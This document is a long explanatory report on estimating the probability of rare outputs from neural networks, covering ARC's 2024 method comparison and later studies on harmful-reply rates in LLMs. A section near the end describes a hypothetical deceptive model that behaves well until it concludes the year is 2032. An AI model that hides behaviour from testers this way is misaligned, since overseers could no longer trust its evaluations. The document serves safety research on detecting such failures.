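Knowing about the network can mean having access to its internals, such as its weights, activations and gradients. It can also mean making assumptions about how the network computes, for instance that each input token adds a fixed amount to the target logit. A third meaning is having an explanation that a person could read, such as "the network outputs this token when the last three input tokens are the same".

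An estimator can use extensive access to a network's internals without anyone understanding what they do. Training works this way, using gradients from every layer. The table lists the access and assumptions that each of five methods requires.

| Method | What it uses besides the output | What it assumes about the computation |
|---|---|---|
| Naive sampling | nothing | nothing |
| ITGIS | gradients of the target logit through every layer | each token contributes to the target logit separately |
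| MHIS | the target logit and its gradients through every layer | inputs with a higher target logit are closer to producing the target |
| QLD | final activations and the unembedding matrix | the part of the activation along one direction is independent of the rest |
| GA-AMLS | final activations, the last normalisation step and the unembedding matrix | each whitened coordinate follows its own Student-t distribution, independently of the others |

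None of the five contains an explanation that a person could read. The 2024 experiments therefore could not show whether such an explanation helps.

### Access to the network's internals

The importance sampling methods, ITGIS and MHIS, generally use more information from inside the network than QLD, which extrapolates from activations. Naive sampling gets a single token from each model run, while QLD gets the final activation, which is 512 numbers. ITGIS and MHIS add a backward pass, which carries information about the target logit through every layer to the input. For a 33-token hex input, that pass produces 512 numbers at each position, or 16,896 in all. QLD reads the unembedding matrix directly, but not the weights of the attention blocks or perceptrons.

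Importance sampling also used more computation per target than QLD. Wu and Hilton ran ITGIS for 256 batches of 256 inputs, with a forward and a backward pass for each input. They ran MHIS as 32 parallel random walks of 3,072 steps each, or 98,304 inputs including the burn-in. Since a backward pass takes about as much computation as a forward pass, ITGIS used roughly twice as much computation as QLD, and MHIS roughly three times as much.

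In the calibrated scores, methods with more access to the network's internals are more accurate. Naive sampling has no such access and does worst. GLD, which records one number per run, does better, QLD does better still, and the two gradient methods do best.

The labels "white-box" and "black-box" oversimplify the comparison. When Hilton presented QLD as a white-box method, meaning one that uses the model's internals, an audience member asked why, since it seemed to use only the logits. Hilton replied that QLD works on the final hidden layer, which is roughly equivalent because a linear transformation turns that layer into the logits. He called the division between white-box and black-box "a little bit arbitrary", pointing out that his black-box methods use gradients. Ordinary training also uses gradients, and people usually call it black-box. The methods he hoped for would make much more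 use of the intermediate layers.

### Assumptions about the computation

ITGIS and MHIS need the same access to the network but make different assumptions. ITGIS assumes that each token makes a separate, additive contribution, whereas MHIS checks each token replacement by running the model on the new input. This assumption did not hurt ITGIS in the one-layer model, but MHIS performed much better in the four-layer one.

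Importance sampling can tolerate false assumptions about the network, given enough draws, because it uses them only to choose which inputs to sample. ITGIS, for example, assumes that tokens contribute separately. If they don't, it favours the wrong inputs, but the weights still make its estimate right on average. Its estimates are more often zero and vary more, but both problems shrink as the number of draws grows. At 65,536 draws this tolerance often helps little, because a search in the wrong place returns zero. QLD, an activation extrapolation method, uses its assumption in the estimate itself, so if the assumption is false, more samples cannot remove the error.

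QLD's assumption of independence also barely counts as knowledge of the network, since people assume independence by default until they find a reason not to, and QLD would assume it for any other network. All QLD uses from this particular network is a table of correlations between activations, the unembedding matrix and a choice of direction. The direction matters because one part of the split has a single dimension and the other has 511, so for most directions the larger part would influence the output far more. Wu and Hilton wanted a direction that was, informally, about 256 times as important as the average one, and chose one by experiment.

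Wu distinguishes deductive reasoning, which infers an object's properties from its structure, from inductive reasoning, which generalises from observed cases to unobserved ones. Naive sampling is purely inductive, while Wu describes activation extrapolation as a hybrid. QLD uses sampled activations to represent everything the network does before the last step, and calculates only the last step from the weights.

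QLD would not qualify as deductive by the standard that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) now uses. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), an account by one of its researchers, gives ARC's usual definition of a "mechanistic" method as one that never relies on unseen behaviour resembling seen behaviour. The rule applies to components of the network as well as to its output. If two neurons are correlated on 100 samples, a mechanistic method may not treat them as correlated in general. QLD's whitening step makes this kind of generalisation about 512 coordinates from 65,536 samples. Importance sampling also fails the test, since Hilton counts it as a form of random sampling.

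The 2024 comparison was therefore between two kinds of sampling-based method. A method that used much more knowledge of the network's structure would start from the input distribution and calculate how each layer changes it. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes one such method, cumulant propagation, which carries an approximate distribution through a network without running the network on any particular input. Cumulants are statistics that describe a distribution's shape, beginning with its mean and variance. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports that cumulant propagation outperforms random sampling on wide multilayer perceptrons with random weights. However, the 2026 comparison counts arithmetic operations, and a small share of auxiliary operations takes up most of the running time. Random weights are also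 the easy case, because training has not built any structure into them.

### An example with matching tokens

The methods may use little information about an output even when that output is easy to explain. Suppose that each input token is drawn independently and uniformly from 1,000 tokens, and that a network outputs the target exactly when the last three tokens are the same. There are 1,000 triggering combinations, each with probability 10^-9, so the target's probability is p = 10^-6.

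At the start, no token is better than any other at any position, so by symmetry ITGIS gives every token the same average score and the proposal stays equal to the original distribution. A run of 65,536 draws then has a 94% chance of containing no hits, in which case the estimate is zero. At a very low temperature, chance can break the tie. If matching pairs raise the target logit and token A happens to be slightly more common in one batch, A's score rises at the other positions, which makes A more common in the next batch. The proposal can end up producing AAA most of the time. Every hit then has nearly the same tiny weight, and the estimate settles at about 10^-9, the probability of AAA alone. This is 1,000 times too low, and the samples do not reveal the error. Switching from A to another token between rounds would not help, because each round would still give about 10^-9 and ITGIS averages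 the rounds.

MHIS can succeed if partial matches raise the target logit. Suppose each matching pair raises it by the same amount, and the temperature is set so that each pair makes an input 100 times more likely under the proposal. Three identical tokens contain three pairs, so each full match is a million times more likely than an input with no matching pair. In the long run, the walk spends about 44% of its time on full matches, 13% on inputs with one matching pair and 43% on inputs with none. The self-normalised estimate is about 10^-6. The walk doesn't need to visit all 1,000 triggers, because they have the same logit and therefore the same weight.

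Suppose instead that the logit and its gradient stay flat until all three tokens match. The walk then replaces tokens at random, as if sampling from the original distribution, and almost every run returns zero. The event and its probability are the same as before, and only the way the network computes the match has changed.

QLD's result depends on how the final activation represents the match. If a single direction represents it, and only a full match activates that direction, a typical set of samples contains none in which the direction is active. Recombining the samples cannot activate it, so the estimate is zero.

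A network could also check the match in two parts, with one direction signaling that the first two of the three tokens are the same and another signaling that the last two are. Each signal appears in about 66 of the 65,536 samples, and the two are independent. If we pair the first direction's value from every sample with the second direction's value from every sample, both signals appear in about 66 × 66 of the 4.3 billion pairs, a fraction of about 10^-6. A researcher who knew about the two checks could therefore use QLD's trick to estimate p to within about 17%.

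QLD itself would probably still return zero. Suppose the two signals are equally strong and the target wins when their total exceeds 1.5 times the strength of one. The shortest vector then lies halfway between the two directions, and the component along it measures the total. No ordinary sample contains both signals, so none has a large enough component along this vector. QLD's general approach suits this case, but it splits the activation along the wrong direction.

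GA-AMLS would give a positive estimate, but for the wrong reason. If its coordinates line up with the two signals, their total has to exceed about 47 standard deviations. The sum of two independent Student-t variables with 5 degrees of freedom does so with probability about 8 × 10^-8, about 13 times lower than the true probability of 10^-6. Moving the threshold from 1.1 to 1.9 times the strength of one signal would lower the estimate from about 4 × 10^-7 to 2 × 10^-8, but the true probability would not change.

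Someone who sees the equality check can find p without running the network. The second and third tokens each match the first with probability 1/1,000, so p is 10^-6. This calculation doesn't depend on whether partial matches raise the logit or on how the final activation encodes the result.

### Knowing the check is not always enough

ARC's *Competing with sampling* has a similar example. Suppose a test for catastrophic outputs fires only if three independent conditions are all met, each of which is met on one input in a million. The joint probability is 10^-18, so sampling the joint event directly would take about 10^18 runs, whereas measuring the three conditions separately would take about three million. A million runs per condition would give only about one hit each, so the estimate would be accurate only to roughly an order of magnitude. Ten times as many runs would improve it considerably.

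Both examples depend on knowing the inputs as well as the network. The tokens in the matching example are independent by construction, but in real text, repeated characters and copied phrases would make three identical tokens far more common than one in a million. David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher who contributed to the theory behind the 2024 study, raises this problem in *Low Probability Estimation* (2025), a post in a series on ARC's research. He imagines a model that misbehaves when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind. If each property appears in 2 of 10,000 samples, assuming independence gives a joint probability of 8 × 10^-12. But prompts with one of these properties may well tend to have the others. This correlation comes from the people writing the prompts, so inspecting the network may not reveal it.

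According to Matolcsi, ARC's answer is that an estimator only has to know as much as the model does. If the model's weights encode the correlation, the estimator should account for it, and otherwise it can ignore it. Matolcsi considers this reasonable, but doubts that it would help predict how often a model will misbehave by accident, because the model may have no information about that either. If a model plans its own misbehaviour, he thinks the task is to extract a belief the model already holds. This is a separate unsolved problem called eliciting latent knowledge, and he does not see how low probability estimation would help with it. He also spent a year at ARC without working out what it means for a model to "know" a probability.

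### Explanations that no person reads

The equality check is easy to describe, but the structural knowledge ARC wants doesn't have to be. ARC expects that the structures in real networks are mostly too complex for anyone to understand fully. It imagines an explanation written in a formal language and an algorithm that uses it to calculate an estimate. The explanation might be as large as the network and just as unreadable. Wu also presents deductive estimates as a way to use a network's internals without anyone having to understand them intuitively. Most interpretability research instead aims for a partial account that people can follow.

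Hilton conceded that "explanation" might be a poor word for such an object. In the algorithms ARC has worked out so far, the object might be something like the singular value decomposition of a matrix, a standard way to break it into simpler pieces. Hilton calls it an explanation only because it allows a deductive estimate.

This definition is loose enough that the explanation could simply state the answer. An estimator that copied out "10^-6" would be accurate without any knowledge of the network. ARC prevents this by requiring one explanation to work for many randomly chosen questions about the same network. In the matching example, knowing about the equality check would also give the right probability for 500 possible tokens, or for inputs in which one token is ten times as common as the others, while 10^-6 would be wrong in both cases.

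In the 2024 study, QLD can reuse its activations for every target token in a setting, but it needs new ones for a new input distribution. ITGIS and MHIS start again for each new target. Apart from the triggers that importance sampling finds, none of these methods accumulates information about the network that would make a different question easier to answer.

### How researchers have read the result

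Wu and Hilton call QLD "an early proof of concept" for deductive estimates, but acknowledge that importance sampling outperformed it. QLD distinguished rarer tokens from more common ones better than a constant estimate could, without finding any triggers. This shows that assuming independence can yield some information from samples that contain no hits. Because QLD takes its activations from sampled runs, the result is much weaker evidence about whether a calculation from the weights alone would work.

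Hilton said in 2025 that the results put black-box methods "kind of in the lead", but he still expected white-box methods to win eventually, for theoretical reasons. When an audience member suggested that ARC did not yet have the right algorithm for transformers, Hilton agreed that it had not shown its approach to work in realistic ones. A mechanistic method has to find and use the large amount of structure in a trained network. ARC had therefore turned to networks with random weights, which lack that structure, and planned to build up from there.

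Matolcsi gives the least favourable reading and considers the study a negative result for ARC's methods. He describes QLD as a very simple method only "vaguely based" on the presumption of independence. He welcomed the experiments but does not treat the result as conclusive, because they were only the first and the work was continuing.

Matolcsi is right that the 2024 ranking is no evidence for ARC's approach. The better QLD represents that approach, the more the ranking counts against it, but Matolcsi's own description suggests that QLD represents it poorly. On Parulekar and Liu's scores, QLD beat importance sampling but did worse than a well-chosen constant, so those scores do not settle the matter in ARC's favour either.

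## Evidence from larger models and full-text outputs

The 2024 experiments used transformers with at most four layers, inputs with independent tokens, and a single output token at temperature 0. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that the failures people worry about are more likely to involve long generated texts or actions in the outside world. Later studies cover much larger models and full-text outputs. Most also change the problem by fixing the prompt and studying the randomness in the model's reply.

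### Random outputs and random inputs

In the 2024 problem, the input distribution gives the probability of every input, and the network determines which inputs are triggers. With a fixed prompt and random decoding, these roles are reversed. Whether a text counts as a failure usually depends on the text alone, and the network determines how probable that text is. Anyone can write down a text that contains a given word, and a single pass through the model then gives its probability,

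p(y) = p(y_1) · p(y_2 | y_1) · … · p(y_L | y_1, …, y_(L−1)),

where y_1 to y_L are the tokens of the completion and every factor also depends on the prompt. At temperature 1 none of these factors is zero, so every completion has some probability, and an altered model can make it likelier. (Some developers cut off the least likely tokens at each step, which does rule out some completions.) At temperature 0 an input either produces the target or doesn't, and a proposal helps only once it reaches inputs that do.

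Suppose a model writes 10 tokens, and a certain word has probability 10^-9 at every step regardless of the preceding tokens. The probability p that a completion contains the word is then about 1 in 100 million. If a proposal distribution raises the word's probability to 0.1 at every step, the word appears in 65% of completions. Importance sampling can then estimate p from 128 draws with a relative error of about 11%, while naive sampling would need about 8 billion completions to match that accuracy. This proposal requires no search for a word to promote, because the target event already specifies it.

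In real text, a word's probability depends on what precedes it, so the main difficulty is sampling all the contexts that can lead to the output. Suppose one completion in 1,000 opens with a magic spell, and "sorceress" appears with probability 10^-4 after a spell and 10^-8 after any other opening. The true probability is then about 1.1 × 10^-7. A proposal distribution that forces the word into the text but doesn't change how often each opening occurs still produces a spell only once in 1,000 draws on average. In 88% of runs of 128 draws, no spell appears and the estimate is about 10^-8, or one-eleventh of the true value.

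Three studies fix the prompt. Angell and colleagues estimate how often a model gives a harmful reply. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal et al., 2026) mostly estimates how often a given word appears, and *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman et al., 2026) studies stories that are unusually hard to read. Jones and colleagues instead consider both random queries and random replies. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) is closest to the 2024 problem because its prompts are random and its replies are mostly deterministic.

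| Study | Models | What is random | What the method uses | Saving over naive sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | five open models, 1 to 14 billion parameters | the reply | weights and token probabilities | 10 to 20 times fewer replies |
| Yang and colleagues | GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2 (2.6 billion parameters) | the completion | gradients through the whole network | over 800 times less compute for p from 10^-8 to 10^-7, on GPT-2 Small |
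| Dorman and colleagues | TinyStories (8 million parameters) | the completion | completions and their scores | no single figure |
| Jones and colleagues | Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and their base models | the query and the reply | mostly output probabilities | forecasts for about 100 times more queries |
| Eshra and colleagues | ten open models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | mostly the prompt | replies only | no single figure |

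None of these teams tested QLD or any other activation extrapolation method, so their results can't confirm or overturn the 2024 ranking. We can learn more from them about how much structural knowledge an estimator needs. None of the five methods uses an explanation of how the network computes its output, although their access to the network ranges from only its replies to all of its weights.

### Altered models as proposals

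Angell and colleagues first showed that testing at temperature 0 can miss many harmful replies. They gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, and had another model judge the replies. At temperature 0, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. When they drew 10,000 replies per request at temperature 1, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of the requests. For Phi-4, the largest of the five models, the figures were 1.0% and 27%.

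To estimate these probabilities with fewer replies, Angell and colleagues sampled from an altered version of the same model that gives harmful replies more often, then reweighted each reply by its probability under the original. They used a tenth of the requests to tune how strongly they altered the model. Altering the model requires access to its weights, but not an understanding of how it decides what to refuse. With 500 replies, they could estimate probabilities of around 10^-4.

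The reference values limit how well these estimates can be checked, because each comes from only 10,000 ordinary replies. A reference value of 10^-3 is based on ten hits and has a 95% confidence interval from about 5 × 10^-4 to 1.8 × 10^-3. The main comparison also leaves out requests with no hits in the reference sample. Some published estimates are far smaller, including one of 5 × 10^-12, but the experiment does not test them. The verified range therefore ends above 10^-5, the probability of the most likely targets in the 2024 study.

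Yang and colleagues studied much rarer events by choosing ones whose probabilities they could compute accurately. In their main test, the model continued the prompt "Once upon a time" for 10, 30 or 50 tokens, and the event was that a given token appeared at least once. For each event, they trained a copy of the model to make the token more likely, penalizing it when its next-token probabilities departed from the original's. They then used the copy as the proposal distribution.

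The penalty is there because a high hit rate is not enough. If h is the share of draws that are hits, the squared relative error of an estimate from N draws is

(1 − h + χ²) / (hN),

where χ² is zero if the proposal makes every hit likelier by the same factor and grows as it neglects some of them. In the ten-token example, h is 0.65 and χ² is 0.68, because the proposal too often produces the word twice. The strength of the penalty involves the same trade-off as the temperature in ITGIS. Yang and colleagues adjust it during training according to how uneven the observed weights are, but they warn that even weights can't rule out a route that the copy has never taken.

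For tokens with probabilities between 10^-8 and 10^-7 in 50-token completions from GPT-2 Small, the trained proposal needed about 1,100 draws to bring 95% of estimates within a factor of ten of the true probability. Naive sampling needed about 92 million. Training takes another 38,400 completions, and with training included, the method used about 1/950 of the compute of naive sampling. On Gemma-2, with 10-token completions, the trained proposal needed about 1,400 draws, four times as many as on GPT-2 Small at the same length. Gemma-2's larger vocabulary may be part of the reason, but with two models it is hard to separate the effect of vocabulary from that of model size.

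The reduction in compute was smaller for combinations of words. For the event that "the", "was" and "connect" all appear in a 10-token completion, compute fell 35-fold if the words had to appear in that order and 11-fold if any order counted. When any order counts, the proposal must cover more ways of producing the words. For combinations with probabilities of around 10^-4 or more, naive sampling took less compute than training a proposal.

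Yang and colleagues also tried proposals that changed only the logits or added the same vector to the activations at every position. These saved less, especially when the estimates had to be more accurate. Being able to change the whole network therefore helped, and nobody had to interpret the changes.

Their training signal was unusually good because it was the log probability of the token in question. An event such as "the agent deletes important data without permission" has no such signal, so they suggest rewarding a necessary step instead, such as issuing a delete command. A signal that also rewards harmless commands only wastes samples, but one that misses some ways of deleting data can leave them out of the estimate, and the penalty would not restore them.

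### A shortcut through the next-token probabilities

The reference values in this study come from a simpler estimator that uses more knowledge of the event. At every step of an ordinary completion, the model computes a probability for each possible next token. Adding up the target's probability at each step until it first appears gives an unbiased estimate of the chance that it appears at all. In the ten-token example, one completion gives ten terms of 10^-9, which add up to the right answer even though the word never appears.

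In the "sorceress" example, 100,000 ordinary completions would include about 100 that open with a spell, enough to estimate the probability to within about 10%. The same completions would provide estimates for every other word. Yang and colleagues used this method to obtain reference values with standard errors of about 1% for some of their rarest tokens. They did not let the competing methods use the shortcut, because most failures have no such formula. Still, for these events, knowing how the output probability breaks down into steps helped more than training a proposal.

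The shortcut of averaging the target token's probability over random inputs doesn't help at temperature 0, because each next-token probability is either 0 or 1. At temperature 1, Wu and Hilton could have averaged over 65,536 inputs and obtained a positive estimate for every token, although a few unusual inputs might have dominated the average. Part of the difficulty of the 2024 test bed therefore comes from its use of temperature 0.

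### Rewriting the end of a text

Dorman and colleagues need neither gradients nor an altered model. They study 100-token stories that TinyStories, a model trained on simple children's stories, writes from a fixed opening. One of their scores is a readability index based on the lengths of words and sentences, and a high value marks text that young children could not read. Their random walk moves through whole stories. Each step cuts the current story at a random point and lets the model write a new ending, which the walk accepts with probability

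min(1, exp(b · [s(new) − s(old)])),

where s is the story's score and b sets how strongly the walk favours high scores. MHIS uses the same general algorithm, but here the model's own probabilities cancel because the model wrote the new ending. The method therefore needs only completions and their scores. Dorman and colleagues ran the walk with a series of values of b and combined the samples to recover the original distribution.

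With about 400 million generated tokens for each approach, the random walk reached stories orders of magnitude rarer than any that direct sampling could measure. Many of the stories that were hardest to read were long repetitions of a single syllable, to which the model nevertheless assigned a high probability. The accuracy of the estimates in the far tail is uncertain because there are no independent values to check them against. Doubling the length of the walks changed some of the estimates for the rarest stories by nearly their full value, so Dorman and colleagues consider them reliable only to an order of magnitude.

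Yang and colleagues tested this method on their token events, for which they did have reference values. It estimated moderately rare events accurately but found no hits for tokens with probabilities below about 10^-5. They gave it 1.38 times the compute of one of their own 128-draw estimates, including training, which was probably far less than Dorman and colleagues had used. The walk is also poorly suited to the event if the score is only weakly related to how close a story is to containing the word.

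### Extrapolating from failure rates

Jones and colleagues extrapolate from the model's outputs rather than its activations. They assign each query an elicitation probability, the chance that a random reply shows the unwanted behaviour, and ask how high the largest such probability will be among many more queries than they have tested. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests a simple rule. If P(n) is the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds, then for large n

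−ln(−ln P(n))

should rise along a straight line as ln n increases. They fit the line to the ten highest values in the test set and extend it.

For example, suppose the top query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10^-6 and the top query in 1,000 has 10^-4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and the rule predicts it will shrink by a third again with each further tenfold increase in queries. The top query in 10,000 should then have a probability of about 0.002, and the top query in 100,000 about 0.02.

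Jones and colleagues tested the rule on queries seeking dangerous chemical and biological information. They used samples of 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. They also fitted a bell curve to the transformed probabilities of all the queries, much as GLD fits one to all the logit gaps. Across their settings, this underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line fitted to the ten highest. Fitting only the extremes might also help activation extrapolation, although GLD has to extrapolate much further, from 65,536 samples to events that occur once in a billion.

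The forecasts need elicitation probabilities as inputs. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues approximated the probability of any harmful reply with the probability of one specific harmful text, or of a keyword within it. Angell and colleagues used importance sampling estimates instead. Using 30% of a set of 7,725 requests, they predicted the worst-case risk among the rest reasonably well.

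A developer who has a less safe variant of a model can also use it to estimate the original's failure rate. The developer blends the two models' logits in different proportions, measures failure rates in the blends where failures are common, and extrapolates the trend to the original. For example, if blends with 40%, 60% and 80% of the original fail in 10%, 1% and 0.1% of runs respectively, a straight line on a log scale predicts a failure rate of 0.01% for the original.

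The trend may not stay straight, and it reflects only the failures that the blends make common. Suppose the original model fails in two ways, with probabilities 10^-6 and 2 × 10^-5, and the variant makes only the rarer kind more common. The extrapolation could then give 10^-6, which is 21 times too low. Importance sampling with the variant as its proposal would often give the same underestimate, but enough draws would correct it.

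### Random prompts in large models

An accurate estimate for one prompt is little help in predicting the probability for another. Angell and colleagues used another model to rewrite each harmful request 25 times, with rewrites that were not designed to trick the target model. For one request, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful reply was 9 × 10^-7 with the original wording and 0.19 with the worst rewrite. If one prompt in 1,000 had a probability of 0.19 and the others 10^-6, nearly all the overall risk would come from those rare prompts. Estimating the risk across all prompts would then require finding them, which is again the random-input problem.

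Eshra and colleagues address that problem in large models using only prompts and replies. They draw 200 Gaussian numbers and turn them into a 40-token prompt using the token embeddings of a second, often much smaller model. The tokens all depend on the same 200 numbers, so unlike those in the 2024 study, they are not independent, but the prompts are still not natural text. The target events are replies of at least 20,000 tokens and replies that consist almost entirely of repetition.

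The estimator works in stages, like GA-AMLS. It keeps the 10% of prompts with the longest replies, makes small random changes to their underlying numbers, and repeats the process with a higher threshold. Unlike the activations in GA-AMLS, every point corresponds to a prompt that someone can run. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the thresholds rose from 878 tokens to 1,719, then 8,118, then 20,000. The estimate was 3.4 × 10^-4 after 3,700 replies. Naive sampling would produce only about one hit on average in that many replies.

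The method's average estimates agreed with direct sampling in four settings where Eshra and colleagues could compare the two. But the evidence covers probabilities only down to about 10^-4, and in 16 of the 40 tests on open models the event was so common that 200 ordinary samples were enough. The results also depend heavily on how the prompts are built. For one Nemotron model, the probability of an overlong reply was 0.55 with prompts built from its own embeddings and 0.009 with prompts built from another model's. Eshra and colleagues therefore present the numbers as a way to compare models under the same conditions, not as failure rates in ordinary use.

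These experiments show that a search can work on random inputs to large models without gradients or any other access to the network. The search could also approach the target events gradually, since a reply of 2,000 tokens is a step towards one of 20,000. There are no such steps towards a rare single token if only the replies are visible. ITGIS and MHIS could use the target token's logit to guide their search, which is one reason they needed access to the network.

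## Rare outputs that no search can find

The searches that worked on larger models could all measure whether one attempt came closer to the target than another, for example by reply length or token probability. Some rare outputs offer no such measure, and for these an importance sampling estimate will almost certainly stay at zero. This is the main argument for continuing with activation-based methods even though they performed worse in the 2024 comparison.

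### Estimating a hash without inverting it

The Alignment Research Center gives the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any input into 256 random-looking bits. A small change to the input changes about half of the bits, so finding an input whose hash starts with 39 zero bits doesn't help find one whose hash starts with 40. Finding a hash with 40 leading zeros therefore takes about 2^40 tries, or 1.1 trillion. A search with 65,536 runs would have about a 1 in 17 million chance of success.

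Importance sampling can't improve on this, because neither gradients nor partial matches show which inputs to favour. But if we treat each bit as a fair coin toss, we get a probability of 2^-40, or about 9 × 10^-13, without running the function.

The activation extrapolation methods from 2024 would not necessarily find this answer. Suppose the final activation stores the first 40 bits in separate directions, and the model outputs the target token only when all 40 are zero. QLD, which splits each activation into two parts and recombines them, would choose the direction that tracks the number of zeros. The highest number among 65,536 random hashes is typically 33, so no recombined sample would reach 40 and the estimate would be zero. Splitting the activation into 40 parts, one for each bit, would give the right answer. The hash example therefore supports presuming independence, but it does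 not support any particular method in the comparison.

### When the presumption is wrong

The estimate of 2^-40 is accurate only if the function has no structure that affects the answer, and test runs can't rule such structure out. We could check that about 1 in 1,000 hashes starts with ten zeros, as expected. But a modified function could pass this check and still return all zeros whenever the input begins with a certain password. If one input in a billion begins with the password, the true probability is about 1,100 times the estimate.

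The error is much larger when a network computes the same thing twice. In the Alignment Research Center's example, the first layer takes an input x and computes h(x), a random-looking bit. The second layer computes h(x) again and checks whether the two values agree, which they always do. An estimator that models one layer at a time and can't predict h treats the two values as independent coin tosses, so it estimates a probability of 1/2 that they agree. If the network compared 40 such bits, the estimated probability that they all agree would be 2^-40, when the true probability is 1.

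| Event | Estimate if the bits are independent | True probability |
|---|---|---|
| a SHA-256 hash starts with 40 zeros | 2^-40 | about 2^-40 |
| the same, with a password that forces zeros | 2^-40 | about 10^-9 |
| 40 hash bits match a second computation of them | 2^-40 | 1 |

ARC's proposed remedy for the last case is to model all the layers together, so that the estimator can detect that both compute h. This creates another difficulty. Suppose a function is equally likely to return 0 on all N possible inputs or to return 1 on exactly one of them, and there is no efficient way to tell which. A reasonable estimate of the probability of a 1 is 1/(2N). An estimator restricted to activations that some input can produce gives a positive answer only if the special input exists, so it would have to solve the search problem. An estimator that also allows impossible activations can return 1/(2N),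 but it will be wrong about a network that checks its own activations for consistency, because it gives those checks some chance of failing when in fact they always pass. ARC suggests tracking only summary statistics, which need not correspond to any possible distribution.

An estimator can sometimes correct its presumption by using structure in the problem. ARC illustrates this with logical formulas made of many clauses, each of which fails only if three particular variables all have the wrong values. A random assignment satisfies one clause with probability 7/8, so the default estimate for C clauses is (7/8)^C. Suppose one variable appears in 20 clauses and satisfies all of them when it is true. When it is false, each clause holds with probability 3/4. Averaged over both values, the chance that all 20 hold is about 0.50, whereas the default estimate is 0.07. Accounting for the repeated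 variable raises the estimate sevenfold without requiring anyone to find a satisfying assignment.

### A model waiting for 2032

Hilton connects the argument to safety with the example of a model that checks, on every input, whether the year is 2032 yet. It behaves as its developers intended unless it concludes that 2032 has arrived, in which case it does something completely different. This is a case of deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well under test in order to pursue other goals later. To trigger the change, testers have to make the model conclude that it is 2032. Changing the dates on newspaper articles may not be enough, because a capable model could detect names and events that don't fit.

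With a good estimator, testers would need only a distribution in which some documents are convincing, such as one that randomises the president's name and other details. Hilton imagines that the model has three neurons that each check one detail, and that it changes its behaviour when all three fire. If each fires on one random document in 1,000, independently of the others, all three fire on one in a billion. A sample of 65,536 documents would contain about 66 firings of each neuron but almost certainly no document on which all three fire. An estimator that calculated from the weights how the three neurons behave together could still give 10^-9, even if nobody knew what makes each one fire.

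The Alignment Research Center argues that such an estimate could be useful even if it were inaccurate. Catastrophic actions are complex, so a harmless model would hardly ever take one by accident, whereas a deceptive model would take one whenever it mistook a test for a real opportunity. If the probability were 10^-20 for the harmless model and 10^-9 for the deceptive one, we could still distinguish them using estimates that were wrong by a factor of 1,000.

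The testers still have to construct the distribution. Matolcsi doubts that they could describe one in which every document looks realistic, or that they could predict that a model might misbehave somewhere in it without being able to name an example. Even with a suitable distribution, the methods from 2024 would not help much. If the three neurons do not affect the final activation until all of them fire, the sampled activations contain nothing to extrapolate from.

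### Lowering the estimate by training

A developer could train a model to reduce its estimated probability of failure. An importance sampling estimate is a weighted count of the triggers that the search found, so lowering it means changing the model's output on those inputs. Developers already do this in adversarial training, where they search for inputs that cause failures and train the model on them until the failures stop. If the search finds no triggers, the estimate is zero and there is nothing to train on.

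Activation extrapolation can give a positive estimate without a trigger, so the Alignment Research Center hopes it could provide a new kind of training signal. For example, the baseline method, GLD, fits a bell curve to the gap between the target logit and the highest logit. Its estimate depends on the gap's mean and standard deviation, which both change smoothly with the model's weights. Gradient descent could therefore adjust the weights to move the mean from 5.6 to 6 standard deviations below zero, which would lower the estimate from 10^-8 to 10^-9. QLD would have to be adapted first, because it relies on a count of sample combinations that changes in jumps.

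Lowering the estimate doesn't necessarily lower the true probability. In the 2032 example, the model's hidden behaviour never appears in the samples, so training could reduce GLD's estimate tenfold without changing that behaviour. Matolcsi raises the same concern about the much more sophisticated estimators that ARC hopes to build. Unless the estimate is very reliable, training against it could exploit its errors.

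Latent adversarial training also doesn't need a triggering input. It searches for small changes to a model's activations that would cause bad behaviour, then trains the model to behave well despite them. The Alignment Research Center compares this to activation extrapolation with a particularly simple model of the activations, the observed values plus Gaussian noise.

### Estimates computed from the weights

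A deductive estimate, calculated from the weights without sampling any runs, would come closer to what the 2032 example requires. ARC's main results so far are for networks much simpler than transformers. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, by Wilson Wu and colleagues, studies multilayer perceptrons with random weights and Gaussian inputs. Each layer multiplies a vector by a weight matrix and applies an activation function, usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The task is to estimate the average output of one particular network over all inputs.

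The method, cumulant propagation, starts from the known statistics of the inputs, which have mean 0, variance 1 and no correlations. Multiplying by the weight matrix W changes a mean m to Wm and a covariance matrix Σ to WΣWᵀ, and this step is exact. The ReLU step usually requires an approximation. For two Gaussian values with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ, the covariance after ReLU is

ρ/4 + ρ²/(4π) + higher powers of ρ.

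With ρ = 0.1, the first two terms give 0.0258, which is correct to three significant figures. In a random network of width n, the correlation between different neurons is typically around 1/√n, or about 0.06 at width 256, so the remaining terms hardly matter. They do matter for the variance of a single neuron, where ρ is 1 and the first two terms give 0.330 instead of the correct 0.341. The algorithm therefore calculates such quantities separately. Without this and one other correction, the error stopped falling as the networks got wider.

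Tracking only means and covariances amounts to treating the activations as Gaussian, which worked poorly in the exploratory phase of the 2024 study. Higher cumulants describe how a distribution departs from a Gaussian, starting with its skew. When the method tracks cumulants up to order K, its mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/n^K. Wilson Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed depth and a small enough target error, the best version needs less computation than sampling by a factor proportional to n. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but most of the experiments used ReLU.

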